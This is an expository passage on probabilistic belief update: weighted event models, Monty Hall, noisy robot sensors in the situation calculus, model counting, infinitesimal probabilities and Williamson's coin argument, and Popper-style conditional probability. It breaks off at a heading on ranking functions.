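Many claims about belief stay true when someone announces them, and people can learn about other things from them. At w1, Zoe's neighbour Max sees the dog but cannot hear the hen, and his degree of belief in a hen is 1/5. The claim that Zoe's degree of belief in a dog is 1/4 is true at w1 and w2, the worlds with a hen, and false at the other two. If someone announces it, Zoe learns nothing, but Max becomes certain that there is a hen.

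### When only one person sees the result

Public announcements give everyone the same information, but often one person learns something and the others see only that she has learned it. In 1998, Alexandru Baltag, Lawrence Moss and Sławomir Solecki introduced a way to represent this with a second model, made up of possible events. Each agent has an accessibility relation between events, just as she has one between worlds. Each event has a precondition, a claim that must be true for the event to occur.

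Van Eijck and Schwarzentruber give the events positive weights as well. They then combine the two models in a product update:

1. Pair each world with every event whose precondition is true there. Each pair is a new world.
2. Make one pair accessible from another for an agent if both the world and the event in it are accessible to her from those in the other pair.
3. Give each pair the weight of its world multiplied by the weight of its event.

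In their example, an urn contains one marble, which is equally likely to be white or black. Mr A looks into the urn while Mrs B watches him. There are two events, "A sees white" and "A sees black", and A can tell them apart but B cannot. The precondition of each is that the marble has the colour in question, so there are only two pairs. A is now certain of the colour. B's degree of belief in white is still 1/2, but she knows that A knows the colour. (Their events can also change facts, which physical actions require.)

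The medical test shows how this works with unequal weights. Suppose a doctor reads the result while the patient watches from across the room. The doctor can tell the event "reads positive" from "reads negative", but the patient cannot. If both events have weight 1, the four worlds keep their weights, and the update only removes the doctor's links between positive and negative worlds. The doctor's degree of belief in the disease is now 1/23 if the result is positive and 1/793 if it is negative. The patient's is still 1/100, and she assigns probability 0.207 to the doctor's being 1/23.

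The events' weights begin to matter when the patient is unsure what happened. Suppose she is out of the room and thinks the odds are 3 to 1 that the doctor left the envelope shut. We add a third event, "leaves it shut", which has weight 3 and can occur at any world. Each of the four original worlds now pairs with two events, making eight worlds with a total weight of 400.

| Event | Total weight of its worlds | Patient's degree of belief that it happened | Doctor's degree of belief in the disease |
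|---|---|---|---|
| Reads positive | 20.7 | about 5% | 1/23 |
| Reads negative | 79.3 | about 20% | 1/793 |
| Leaves it shut | 300 | 75% | 1/100 |

Van Eijck and Schwarzentruber require accessibility between events to be an equivalence relation, so the patient cannot rule out what really happened. Their models therefore cannot represent a case where the doctor has read the result but the patient is certain that the envelope is still shut.

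### Three sources of probability

The first probabilistic versions of these updates date from 2003. Kooi (2003) developed a logic for public announcements in probabilistic models in *Knowledge, Chance, and Change* and a related article. That year, van Benthem added events whose chance of occurring depends on the world. Van Benthem and colleagues illustrate the need for these "occurrence probabilities" with the quizmaster puzzle, or Monty Hall problem.

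A car is behind one of three doors, with equal probability. A contestant picks door 1. The quizmaster, who knows where the car is, must open one of the other two doors without revealing the car. If the car is behind door 1, he chooses between them at random. He opens door 3. If the contestant merely deletes the world where the car is behind door 3, doors 1 and 2 seem equally likely.

But the contestant has also learned that the quizmaster chose to open door 3. The chance of this was 1/2 if the car is behind door 1, and 1 if it is behind door 2, because in that case the quizmaster had no choice. Multiplying the equal weights of the two worlds by these chances and renormalising gives a probability of 1/3 that the car is behind door 1 and 2/3 that it is behind door 2, so the contestant should switch. Conditioning gives the right answer here as long as the worlds specify which door the quizmaster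 opens as well as where the car is.

In van Eijck and Schwarzentruber's simpler models, the weight of an event cannot depend on the world. A modeller can get the same result by splitting the event "opens door 3" into two versions that the contestant cannot tell apart. One has weight 1/2 and the precondition that the car is behind door 1, and the other has weight 1 and the precondition that the car is behind door 2.

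The 2009 paper by van Benthem and colleagues adds a third kind of probability, for an observer who is unsure which event she is observing. The new probability of a world paired with an event is proportional to

prior probability of the world × occurrence probability of the event × observation probability of the event.

Their example is a hypochondriac who reads about a disease that affects one person in 100,000. A certain gland is swollen in 97% of people with the disease and never in anyone else. He feels his own gland but cannot tell whether it is swollen, so he puts the chance at 50%. Every product then contains the same factor of 1/2, which cancels, so his degree of belief that he has the disease stays at 1 in 100,000. If the feel of the gland had favoured "swollen" by 80% to 20%, his degree of belief would have risen to about 1 in 25,600.

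Jeffrey's rule, an older method for uncertain evidence, gives a very different answer. It takes the 50% as his new degree of belief that the gland is swollen, and keeps his old conditional probabilities given "swollen" and given "normal". Since only people with the disease have a swollen gland, his degree of belief that he has the disease would jump to about 1/2.

In the product rule, the 50% is what his fingers indicate before he takes the rarity of the disease into account, whereas in Jeffrey's rule it is his opinion after he has taken everything into account. The product rule suits this story better, because someone who knows how rare swollen glands are should not end up at 50% after an inconclusive touch. Van Benthem and colleagues do not claim that their rule is the only correct one, and they also consider agents who weight the three factors unequally.

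### The cost of checking a claim

The same paper shows how to translate any claim about degrees of belief after an update into a claim about degrees of belief before it. A new degree is a ratio of sums of old ones, so "the new degree of p is r" becomes an equation between sums. The translation therefore needs Fagin and Halpern's linear inequalities, not just statements that give the probability of a single claim.

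A computer can also check claims directly in a given model. Van Eijck and Schwarzentruber's algorithm for claims without updates starts with the innermost parts of the claim and stores the set of worlds where each part is true, so it never evaluates a part twice. For a claim of length n and a model with m worlds, the number of steps is at most proportional to n²m³. Doubling the number of worlds multiplies this bound by eight, which is manageable for models of moderate size.

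Event models can make the task much harder, because each update may multiply the number of worlds. If a model has four worlds and each update has three events that can occur in every world, twenty updates produce about 14 billion worlds. An algorithm can save memory by generating worlds only as needed, but it may still take exponential time.

Van Eijck and Schwarzentruber prove that checking claims about such updates is PSPACE-complete if there are at least two agents and the language can express a choice between updates. This means the problem can be solved with memory that grows only polynomially with the input, and is at least as hard as every other problem that can be solved this way. Their proof encodes statements of the form "for every value of p₁ there is a value of p₂ such that ...". Each variable has a choice between two updates, one that adds a branch to the model to represent "true"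 and one that changes nothing.

Van Eijck and Schwarzentruber prove hardness for models without probabilities and then add arbitrary weights, so the difficulty comes from the events, not the weights. A fixed series of public announcements avoids this difficulty, because deleting worlds makes the model smaller and cutting links leaves the number of worlds the same.

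## Acting and sensing: weights that change with events

An announcement changes what people know about the yard but not the yard itself. A robot that drives towards a wall changes both its distance from the wall and its information about that distance. Its motors and sensors are unreliable, so it cannot be sure how far it has moved or how far away the wall is. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors in the Situation Calculus* (Bacchus, Halpern and Levesque, 1995) shows how the weights should change when such a robot takes a reading. Their longer 1999 paper, *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus*, adds noisy movement.

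### Situations as histories

The situation calculus is a logical language for describing change, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes set out in 1969. A situation is a history, made up of an initial state of the world and all the actions since. S₀ is the actual initial situation, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. Some axioms specify when an action is possible. For example, a robot can pick up an object only if the robot is next to it and holding nothing, and the object is not heavy.

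Other axioms specify what the actions change, with one axiom for each changeable fact. An object is broken after an action if and only if

- the action was dropping it, and it was fragile,
- the action was exploding a bomb next to it, or
- it was already broken, and the action was not repairing it.

Since the axiom covers every action, it also determines what stays the same. Going for a walk is not on the list, so a broken vase is still broken after a walk. Without such axioms, a modeller would have to write down, for each action, every fact that it does not change. Computer scientists call this the frame problem, and the solution used here is Raymond Reiter's.

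### From accessible situations to weights

Robert Moore brought knowledge into the situation calculus by treating situations as possible worlds. K(s', s) means that s' is accessible from s, and the truth clause for knowledge is the same as before. Richard Scherl and Levesque added a rule for how accessibility changes. After an action, the accessible situations are those that result from doing the same action in the situations that were accessible before, except where the action was impossible or a sensor would have given a different result. A robot that reads its exact distance from the wall therefore knows that distance afterwards.

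Real sensors are less exact. Suppose a sensor can be off by up to 2 metres, and a robot takes many readings, all between 2.8 and 3.1. The robot can infer from the highest and lowest readings that the distance is between 1.1 and 4.8 metres. Further readings of 3 add nothing to this knowledge, although they should make the robot more confident that the distance is close to 3. Accessibility cannot represent this added confidence, because a reading either excludes a situation or leaves it open.

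Bacchus and colleagues therefore add a weight p(s', s), which the agent gives to situation s' when the actual situation is s. (The letter p stands for a weight here, not for a proposition.) Each situation thus has its own list of weights, as in the earlier models that allow false certainty. For exact actions and sensor readings, the scheme works as follows:

1. **Initial weights.** p(s', S₀) is never negative, and it is zero if s' is not accessible from S₀. The total is positive and finite.
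2. **Likelihoods.** The modeller specifies a number ℓ(a, s) for each action a and situation s. If the action is a sensor reading, this is the probability of getting that reading in s. If it is an ordinary action without noise, the number is 1.
3. **Update.** When a happens in s, the new weight of do(a, s') is p(s', s) × ℓ(a, s'), provided that a is possible in s'. Every other situation gets weight zero.
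4. **Degree of belief.** As before, the agent's degree of belief in a proposition is that proposition's share of the total weight.

Step 3 gives zero weight to every situation with a different history, so the agent never doubts which readings it has received or which exact actions it has carried out.

### A robot and a wall

Suppose a robot is 1, 2 or 3 metres from a wall and gives each distance weight 1. A sonar reading has likelihood 0.8 if it is correct and 0.1 if it is wrong. The sonar reads "2", the robot moves exactly 1 metre closer, and the sonar then reads "1".

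| Distance at the start | Initial weight | Weight after reading "2" | Distance after the move | Weight after reading "1" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 1 | 0.1 | 0 metres | 0.01 |
| 2 metres | 1 | 0.8 | 1 metre | 0.64 |
| 3 metres | 1 | 0.1 | 2 metres | 0.01 |

After the first reading, the weights add up to 1, so the robot's degree of belief that the wall is 2 metres away is 0.8. The move changes the distances but not the weights, so the robot then believes to degree 0.8 that the wall is 1 metre away. After the second reading, this degree of belief rises to 0.64/0.66, or about 0.97.

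Each reading favours the middle row over each of the others by 8 to 1, and the two together favour it by 64 to 1. The readings "2" and "1" support each other only because the robot accounts for its movement. If it forgot that it had moved, the second reading would leave the weights for 1, 2 and 3 metres at 0.08, 0.08 and 0.01, and the robot would think 1 metre and 2 metres equally likely.

A reading has the effect of Bayesian conditioning, because it changes the ratios between the weights while the distances stay the same. An exact movement instead transfers the weight of each situation to its successor, where different things are true. Bacchus and colleagues relate this transfer to David Lewis's "imaging", a way of updating beliefs in which the probability of each excluded world moves to the closest remaining one.

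One of their own examples starts with unequal weights. A robot on a line gives probability 1/2 to being at position 10 and 1/8 each to positions 8, 9, 11 and 12. Its sensor gives the right position with likelihood 0.5 and each neighbouring position with likelihood 0.25. After a reading of 11, position 10 is still the most likely, with probability 4/7, against 2/7 for 11 and 1/7 for 12. A second reading of 11 raises the probability of 11 to 4/9, equal to that of 10. The robot then moves back exactly two units, reads 9 and returns. Position 11 now has probability 8/13, the same as if the robot had stayed where it was and read 11 a third time.

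### What a reading is evidence for

A likelihood can depend on any feature of the situation, including features that the sensor does not measure. In an example from Bacchus and colleagues, a room may or may not contain a book and its light may be on or off, with all four combinations equally likely. An agent's sensor detects a book only when the light is on, so if the sensor detects one, the agent should be certain that the light is on. Conditioning only on the book being in the room would leave the probability that the light is on at 1/2.

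The contestant in the quizmaster puzzle makes a similar mistake by conditioning only on the fact that the car is not behind the opened door. The situation calculus treats a sensor reading as an action with its own likelihood, so the update rule gives the right answer without special treatment.

*Reasoning about Discrete and Continuous Noisy Sensors and Effectors in Dynamical Systems* describes a sonar whose errors have variance 1 at normal temperatures and 16 below freezing. A robot that knows its distance from the wall could use this sonar as a crude thermometer. An accurate reading multiplies the odds against freezing by 4, because small errors are more common at normal temperatures. A reading that is off by 4 units multiplies the odds of freezing by about 450.

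A single action can both change the world and provide information about it. The agent then has to account for the physical change as well as condition on the reading. The update rule does both by assigning the new weight to the situation that results from the action.

### Noisy movement

A robot that tries to move one unit may end up moving none or two. Bacchus and colleagues model this by keeping every action deterministic and making the robot uncertain about *which* action occurred. In advance(1, 2), for instance, the robot tries to move one unit but moves two. The robot controls the first number but cannot observe the second, so it cannot tell this action from advance(1, 1) or advance(1, 0).

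Extra axioms specify which actions the agent cannot tell apart. If a occurs, the update rule now covers every action a' that is indistinguishable from a and possible in s'. The new weight of do(a', s') is p(s', s) × ℓ(a', s'). Each old situation therefore has several successors, which share its weight, much as a world can pair with several events in a product update.

For example, suppose the robot on the line moves the distance it intended with likelihood 0.5, and one unit more or one unit less with likelihood 0.25 each. It starts with the probabilities from the end of the last example, tries to move one unit forward, tries to move one unit back, and then reads 11.

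| Position | At the start | After trying to move forward | After trying to move back | After reading 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| 9 | 0% | 0% | 12% | 0% |
| 10 | 31% | 8% | 27% | 24% |
| 11 | 62% | 31% | 33% | 58% |
| 12 | 8% | 40% | 20% | 18% |
| 13 | 0% | 19% | 6% | 0% |
| 14 | 0% | 2% | 0.5% | 0% |

After the first move, for example, the robot is at 12 if it was at 10 and moved two units, was at 11 and moved one, or was at 12 and did not move. The probability that it is at 12 is 4/13 × 1/4 + 8/13 × 1/2 + 1/13 × 1/4 = 21/52, or about 40%.

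Trying to move back does not restore the robot's original beliefs. Its degree of belief that it is at 11 has fallen from 62% to 33%, and its probability is now spread over seven positions. The reading raises that degree to 58%, so one measurement removes most of the uncertainty that the two moves added.

The method also works for actions whose results are not numbers. Suppose that a fragile object breaks with probability 0.8 when dropped, and a sturdy one never breaks. If an agent believes to degree 0.5 that an intact object is fragile and then drops it, the agent will believe to degree 0.4 that the object is broken.

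If the robot's initial beliefs, movement errors and sensor errors all follow normal distributions, its later beliefs do too, so it only needs to track a mean and a variance. Suppose its belief about its position has mean 10 and variance 3, and it tries to move one unit forward with an error of variance 1. The mean rises to 11 and the variances add to 4. If a sensor whose errors also have variance 4 now reads 13, the new mean is 12, halfway between the old mean and the reading, and the variance falls to 2. Engineers call this method Kalman filtering, and Bacchus and colleagues derive it as a special case of their update rule, using a discrete approximation to the normal distribution.

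### From sums to integrals

They need the approximation because their scheme calculates degrees of belief by summing over situations. If the distance to the wall can be any real number from 2 to 12, and all are equally likely, each exact distance has probability zero. The robot's degree of belief that the distance is at most 9 should be 0.7, but adding zeros cannot give that result. The usual remedy is to replace weights with densities and sums with integrals, but it is unclear what integrating over a set of histories would mean.

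Belle and Levesque (2014), in *Robot Location Estimation in the Situation Calculus*, solve this by integrating over the initial values of the quantities instead. They assume that there is exactly one initial situation for each combination of values. For any given series of exact actions and readings, each initial situation leads to exactly one later situation. So the degree of belief in a proposition after the series is

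the integral of (initial density × likelihoods of the actions and readings), over the initial values from which the proposition comes out true,

divided by the same integral over all initial values. For quantities with separate values, such as whether a window is open, a sum takes the place of the integral.

Integrating over the *current* values would give the wrong result because several histories can lead to the same value. Suppose the robot moves 4 units towards the wall but stops if it touches the wall. All the initial distances from 2 to 4 now lead to a distance of 0, so the robot believes to degree 0.2 that it is touching the wall. The remaining probability is still spread evenly, over distances from 0 to 8. If the robot then backs away 4 units, it believes to degree 0.2 that its distance is exactly 4. If it had backed away first and then returned, its degree of belief that the distance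 is exactly 4 would be 0. These changes all follow from the axiom about how movement affects distance, so the modeller does not need to anticipate them.

Belle and Levesque also give this robot a sonar whose errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. Before the robot moves, its degree of belief that the distance is between 5 and 5.5 is 0.05. A reading of 5.3 raises this to about 0.38. After another reading, of 5.6, the robot is about 99% sure that the distance is between 4.5 and 6.5.

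For noisy movement, *Reasoning about Discrete and Continuous Noisy Sensors and Effectors in Dynamical Systems* also integrates over the distances the robot might actually have moved. In one example, a robot is certain it is between 10 and 12 units from the wall. It tries to move 2 units away and then 2 units back, and the error in each movement has a standard deviation of 1. Its degree of belief that it is at least 10 units from the wall falls from 1 to about 0.74.

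The paper requires that the alternatives to an action all be of the same type. A robot that tries to move 3 units may move 2.9, but it cannot end up unlocking a door. The original scheme has no such restriction. The restriction makes the definition of belief simpler, and according to the paper, noise in robotics usually consists of errors in a quantity.

### Regression

Belle and Levesque's definition expresses later beliefs in terms of initial values. Regression does this more generally, using the axioms to turn a question about what will be true after some actions into a question about what is true now. For example, the robot will be 1 metre from the wall after moving 1 metre closer if and only if it is 2 metres away now. With a longer series of actions, regression works backwards from the last action to the initial situation.

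For degrees of belief, regression must also keep track of the likelihoods. For example, we can calculate how strongly the first robot will believe that it is 1 metre from the wall after it reads "2", moves 1 metre closer and reads "1". It will be 1 metre away only if it started 2 metres away, so the numerator is that starting distance's initial weight multiplied by the likelihoods of the two readings, or 1 × 0.8 × 0.8. The denominator is the sum of the corresponding products for all three starting distances, 0.01 + 0.64 + 0.01. We again get 64/66, without constructing any of the later situations.

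Regression saves the most work when a question concerns only a few facts. But each backward step can replace a simple claim with a longer one, so the initial question may become very long.

### Only-believing and model counting

*Epistemic Modal Logic Meets Algebraic Model Counting* (Liu and Belle, 2026) combines regression with a method for counting the worlds where a claim is true. It starts from "only-knowing", an idea Levesque introduced in 1990. Suppose a robot knows that it is holding object A or object B. It might also know that it is holding A, so nothing follows about what it does not know. But if the disjunction is *all* that it knows, the accessible worlds are exactly those where it is true. The robot then does not know that it is holding A, nor that it is holding B, nor that it is holding some third object C.

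Nested claims also follow, such as the claim that the robot knows that it does not know it is holding A. To check this, Liu and Belle first evaluate the inner claim, "the robot knows that it is holding A". This is false because the robot is holding only B in one accessible world. Since the robot has the same accessible worlds at every world, the inner claim is false at every world, and a computer can replace it with "false". The remaining check needs only ordinary propositional logic.

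"Only-believing" is the version with degrees. Suppose all that the robot believes is that it is holding A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.6, and that the two are independent. Weighted model counting then finds its degree of belief in any claim about A and B by adding up the weights of the worlds where the claim is true. For "A or B", the calculation is:

| World | Calculation | Weight |
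|---|---|---|
| Holding A and B | 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Holding only A | 0.8 × 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Holding only B | 0.2 × 0.6 | 0.12 |
| Total | | 0.92 |

Nested degrees of belief again work from the inside out. "The robot is holding A, and its degree of belief that it is holding both is 0.48" has probability 0.8, because the second part is true at every world and so doesn't affect the probability. Liu and Belle use the same procedure for knowledge by replacing addition with "or" and multiplication with "and". The procedure then checks whether a claim is true in at least one world instead of calculating its weight.

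To handle actions, they apply regression to each series of actions that the robot cannot tell apart from the actual one, multiply each result by the likelihood of its series, and add up the products. In their example, the robot initially gives probability 1/2 to holding A and, independently, 1/2 to holding B. It tries to pick up an object, but the actions "picks up A" and "picks up B" are equally likely and indistinguishable to it. After "picks up A", it is holding A unless it was holding only B before. After "picks up B", it is not holding A. The robot initially gives probability 3/4 to not holding only B, so afterwards it believes to degree 3/4 × 1/2 + 0 × 1/2 = 0.375 that it is holding A.

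Liu and Belle prove that for questions of a fixed size, the problem belongs to the complexity class P^#P[O(1)]. A computer can solve problems in this class in polynomial time if it can make a fixed number of calls to a procedure that counts the solutions of logical formulas. Counting solutions is very hard in general. When the problem includes actions, the result also assumes a fixed number of possible actions and axioms of a fixed size.

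The bound seems looser than necessary when the basic claims are independent, as Liu and Belle assume. A question of fixed size mentions only a fixed number of basic claims, and the probabilities for the others sum to 1 and drop out. Counting becomes much harder when the claims depend on each other. Liu and Belle describe extending their approach to such cases by adding auxiliary claims or by using conditional probabilities as weights. They also suggest compiling the agent's beliefs into a circuit, a data structure that may take exponential time to build but then makes many questions quick to answer. They have not yet implemented their procedure.

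A more serious restriction is that each action must have the same likelihood in every situation. This excludes noisy sensors, because a sonar is informative only if its readings are more likely at some distances than at others. Their method therefore cannot handle the robot at the wall. An earlier regression method by Liu and Gerhard Lakemeyer covers sensing, but it can produce infinite sums that no general procedure can evaluate.

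### Where the numbers come from, and whose beliefs they are

McCarthy and Hayes doubted in 1969 that people would ordinarily have the information needed to assign numerical probabilities. The situation calculus can partly accommodate this doubt, because its axioms need not determine a single set of initial weights. In an example from *Reasoning about Discrete and Continuous Noisy Sensors and Effectors in Dynamical Systems*, the robot, under the axioms, gives equal weight either to distances 2 and 3 or to all whole numbers from 1 to 10. Its degree of belief that the distance is at most 3 is then either 1 or 0.3, so the axioms guarantee only that it is at least 0.3. This uncertainty belongs to the modeller, since the robot has definite degrees of belief in each model that satisfies the axioms.

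The modeller also has to supply the likelihoods, usually from tests of the sensors and motors. The update rule never revises them, so if the sonar is less reliable than the modeller assumed, the robot will become too confident. A modeller who is unsure how reliable the sonar is can include its quality in each situation, with one set of likelihoods for a good sonar and another for a faulty one. Conflicting readings will then shift weight towards the situations where the sonar is faulty. But the modeller still has to specify how often a faulty sonar goes wrong.

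If a reading has likelihood zero in every situation with positive weight, the robot's degrees of belief are undefined, as with ordinary conditioning. Belle and Levesque accept this consequence.

The original scheme has only one agent, so p(s', s) doesn't indicate whose weight it is. Bacchus and colleagues show how to translate their situations into a framework for several agents. Each agent has a local state that records what it has learned, and it cannot distinguish two situations if its local state is the same in both. If there were a second robot in the room, each robot would need its own weights, and the axioms would have to specify what each can observe of the other's movements and readings. Event models already specify this for communication.

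## When zero weight does not mean impossible

With the radio playing, Zoe gave zero weight to the empty yard, although her information did not rule it out. The modeller could have avoided this by giving every world a positive weight. When there are infinitely many worlds, this is sometimes impossible, so an agent may have to give zero weight to worlds she rightly leaves open.

### An endless run of coin tosses

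Suppose someone tosses a fair coin forever. Each world is an endless sequence of heads and tails, and an agent who has seen none of the tosses considers every sequence possible. Her degree of belief that the first n tosses all land heads is 1/2ⁿ. If every toss lands heads, then the first n do, so her degree of belief that every toss lands heads is at most 1/2ⁿ for every n. The only non-negative real number that small is zero. The same argument gives every other sequence a degree of belief of zero, even though one of the sequences must occur.

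Some worlds must have zero weight even if the weights are unequal. If the weights add up to 1, at most one world can weigh more than 1/2, at most two can weigh more than 1/3, and so on. We could therefore list all the worlds with positive weight, starting with the heaviest. But Georg Cantor proved that no list contains all the endless sequences, so this list must leave some out.

So the agent is certain that at least one toss will land tails, although this is false in a world open to her. She is certain of each sequence that it will not occur, and also certain that one of them will, so her certainties cannot all be true.

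Adding up the weights of single worlds no longer gives her degrees of belief, since the sum of zeros is zero. The modeller has to assign probabilities to sets of worlds instead, such as 1/8 to "the first three tosses land heads", much as densities did for the robot's distance from the wall.

### A fair lottery over the natural numbers

We can list the natural numbers, so each could have a positive weight, but the weights could not all be equal. Equal weights would add up to either zero or infinity, as they would for the coin that someone tosses until it lands heads.

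Bruno de Finetti thought a fair lottery of this kind conceivable and gave each number probability zero. This means giving up countable additivity, the principle that the probability that some proposition in an infinite list of mutually exclusive propositions is true equals the sum of their probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* illustrates the choice with ravens. Suppose someone believes to degree 1/2 that at least one raven people ever observe will not be black. Under countable additivity, there must be some number n for which she is nearly certain that the first exception, if there is one, will be among the first n ravens. To treat all positions alike, she must give each of them probability zero. But then ordinary conditioning can never convince her that the tenth raven is the first exception, even if she sees that it is white.

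Another approach keeps the equal weights but uses a larger number system. Harris (2026), in *Discrete Distributions and Their Limit Theorems in the Surreal Numbers*, imagines a man who falls asleep under a tree and is equally likely to wake up in any minute, with no limit on how long he sleeps. The surreal numbers include all the real numbers, an infinite number ω and its reciprocal 1/ω. This reciprocal is an infinitesimal, meaning that it is positive but smaller than every positive real number. If each minute has weight 1 and the total is ω, the probability that he wakes in any given minute is 1/ω.

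Harris works with sets of numbers that follow a repeating pattern, apart from finitely many exceptions. The even numbers have size ω/2, so the man wakes up in an even minute with probability 1/2. The odd numbers above 1 have size ω/2 − 1, which gives a probability of 1/2 − 1/ω. Four conditions are enough to fix all these sizes:

- The size of a finite set is the number of its members.
- The sizes of sets that do not overlap add up.
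- The set of all natural numbers has size ω.
- If we sort the numbers by their remainder on division by q, the q resulting sets have equal sizes.

For sets without such a pattern, like the perfect squares, a more general theory by Lynch and Mackey needs a further axiom, and the sizes it assigns may not be unique. Infinitesimals do not restore countable additivity in the usual sense either. The first n minutes have a total probability of n/ω, which is infinitesimal for every whole number n, so the running totals never approach 1.

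### Should every open world have positive probability?

Regularity is the requirement that every possible outcome have positive probability. *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches to uniform processes* (Bottazzi and Katz, 2025) lists Kemeny, Shimony, Carnap and Stalnaker among the early advocates of regularity. David Lewis also held it, writing that "Zero chance is no chance, and nothing with zero chance ever happens."

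Regularity distinguishes the unlikely from the impossible, and it makes a proposition more probable whenever it is true in additional worlds. It also lets an agent condition on anything that might be true. Suppose she learns that the endless sequence of tosses is one of five particular sequences. Her degree of belief in each should presumably be 1/5, but if all five have probability zero, the ratio for her conditional probability is 0/0. *Non-Archimedean Probability* (2011) raises this objection to the standard theory and gives every sequence the same infinitesimal probability, which yields 1/5.

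Timothy Williamson argued in 2007 that regularity fails even if probabilities can be infinitesimal. Let x be the probability that every toss lands heads, and y the probability that every toss *after the first* lands heads.

1. The first toss is fair and independent of the others, so x = y/2.
2. The tosses from the second onwards form a series of exactly the same kind as the whole series. They only start a second later, so x = y.
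3. So x = x/2, which means that x is zero.

The argument never assumes that x is a real number, so it applies to infinitesimals too.

Howson (2019), in *Timothy Williamson's Coin-Flipping Argument*, rejects the second step of Williamson's argument. "Every toss lands heads" is true in one world, while "every toss after the first lands heads" is true in two, because the first toss can land either way. If all worlds have the same positive weight, the second statement must have twice the weight of the first. Howson adds that much earlier work by Bernstein and Wattenberg implies that giving all worlds the same positive weight is consistent.

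Williamson also gave a version with a second coin, whose first toss happens at the same time as the first coin's second toss. The probability that the second coin always lands heads should equal x, because it doesn't matter when a series starts. It should also equal y, because from then on the two coins are tossed in parallel. Howson again replies that y covers two sequences. This reply seems incomplete, because the comparison is now between different coins, and neither proposition entails the other.

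Howson describes a model by Peter Loeb, for a single coin, that suggests a better answer. The coin is tossed N times, where N is an infinite whole number in an extended number system, and each sequence of outcomes has probability 1/2ᴺ. The first coin has N − 1 tosses left after its first toss. The second coin can have either N tosses, so that its run of heads has probability x, or N − 1 tosses, so that the run has probability y, but not both.

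Bottazzi and Katz similarly argue that numbering a vast collection of tosses 1, 2, 3 and so on is a modelling choice, and that the series matches its own continuation only because of this choice. But Williamson's example stipulates a series numbered this way, so models like Loeb's describe a different example.

*Regularity and infinitely tossed coins* (Howson 2017) concludes that a corrected version of Williamson's argument refutes the principle that moving a pattern of results one toss later never changes its probability, and does not refute regularity. The principle holds for real-valued probabilities, but with regular ones the move sometimes changes the probability.

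A fair spinner has the same problem. Let a be an irrational fraction of a full turn, and take the set of points at a, 2a, 3a and so on around the circle. Rotating this set by a moves each point to the next one's place, so the new set is the old one without its first point. If every point has positive probability, the new set is less probable than the old one, but rotating a set on a fair spinner should not change its probability.

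Howson replies that the difference is only infinitesimal and should be an acceptable error. But anyone who accepts errors that small has little reason to object to rounding an infinitesimal to zero. Pruss, in *Non-Classical Probabilities Invariant Under Symmetries* (2020), leans towards real-valued probabilities because they preserve symmetries more easily. Bottazzi and Katz deny that the physical spinner has to respect every rotation. They also show that none of the usual sets of assumptions about the spinner determines a single model, with or without infinitesimals.

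The symmetry argument seems stronger for physical chances than for degrees of belief. A chance should depend on the coin and how someone tosses it, whereas an agent can reasonably be more confident of a proposition because it is true in one more of the worlds open to her.

### Keeping accessibility and probability apart

A model can represent a sequence as possible without using infinitesimals. In Fagin and Halpern's models, which have both an accessibility relation and probability spaces, every sequence can be accessible while each has probability zero. The agent then assigns probability one to some toss landing tails, but does not know that one will, because the all-heads sequence is accessible.

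In such a case, the modeller has to specify the accessibility relation separately from the weights. The earlier rule counts a world as accessible only if its weight is positive, so no sequence would be accessible and the agent would know everything, including contradictions.

This design preserves the symmetries of the coin and the spinner, and it seems the simplest option if the only aim is to distinguish the improbable from the impossible. But it treats all propositions of probability zero alike when the agent has to act. A ticket that pays a million dollars if every toss lands heads has the same expected value as one that pays if a contradiction is true. Accessibility also doesn't determine what the agent should believe after learning that one of five sequences has occurred, because all five worlds remain open and the ratio formula for conditional probability gives 0/0 for each.

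### When the agent is surprised

The same difficulty arises with only four worlds. With the radio playing, Zoe's weights for w1 to w4 are 1, 3, 0 and 0, so she is certain that there is a hen. If the yard actually contains only a dog (w3), conditioning cannot correct her mistake. Conditioning on information with positive weight leaves her degree of belief in "no hen" at zero, because zero divided by a positive number is zero. If she looks over the fence and sees that there is no hen, the remaining worlds have a total weight of zero, so her new degrees of belief are undefined.

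Infinitesimal weights would help here. If w3 and w4 weigh 4ε and 2ε, where ε is infinitesimal, Zoe is almost certain of a hen at first. When she sees that there is none, her degree of belief in a dog becomes 4ε/6ε, or 2/3. Two other remedies give similar results without infinitesimals.

### Conditional probability as the starting point

In the usual theory, the probability of A given B is a ratio of two unconditional probabilities. Karl Popper reversed the order in the 1950s by taking conditional probability as the basic notion, as did the mathematician Alfréd Rényi, and Bas van Fraassen later developed the approach. In a simple version, P(A | B) has a value for every B that is true in at least one world, and it obeys three rules:

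1. For each such B, the values P(A | B) obey the axioms of probability, and P(B | B) = 1.
2. P(A and B | C) = P(A | B and C) × P(B | C), provided that B and C can be true together.
3. The agent's present degree of belief in A is P(A | W), where W is the set of all worlds.

If B has positive probability, taking C to be W in the second rule gives the familiar ratio. If B has probability zero, the rule reduces to 0 = P(A | B) × 0, which is true whatever P(A | B) is. The agent's opinion about A given B can therefore set the value of P(A | B).

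When there are finitely many worlds, we can write such opinions as a series of weight lists, with each world on exactly one list. Suppose Zoe's first list gives w1 and w2 the weights 1 and 3, and her second gives w3 and w4 the weights 4 and 2. To find her degrees of belief given B, we

- delete the worlds where B is false,
- take the first list that still has a world on it, and
- normalise the remaining weights on that list.

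Before she looks over the fence, the first list applies, and her degrees of belief are 1 for a hen and 1/4 for a dog. When she sees that there is no hen, the first list becomes empty. The second list then applies, and her degrees of belief are 0 for a hen and 4/6 for a dog.

The method also works for the endless coin tosses. Given that every toss after the first lands heads, the probability that all the tosses, including the first, land heads is 1/2, although both propositions have an unconditional probability of zero. Because such probabilities keep these zeros, they only partly satisfy the intuitions behind regularity. According to *Non-Classical Probabilities Invariant Under Symmetries*, this is why they can respect more symmetries than regular probabilities.

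Suppose Zoe then has a second surprise, when she realises that she looked into the wrong yard and that there is a hen in the right one. Deleting w1 and w2 has left her with no opinions about what to believe in that case. She could have kept them on a later list, but the three rules do not determine where they should go. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn criticises this lack of a complete account of belief change, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which notes that Harper had pointed it out in 1976. Spohn also objects that these functions lack a reasonable notion of independence.

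### Ranking functions

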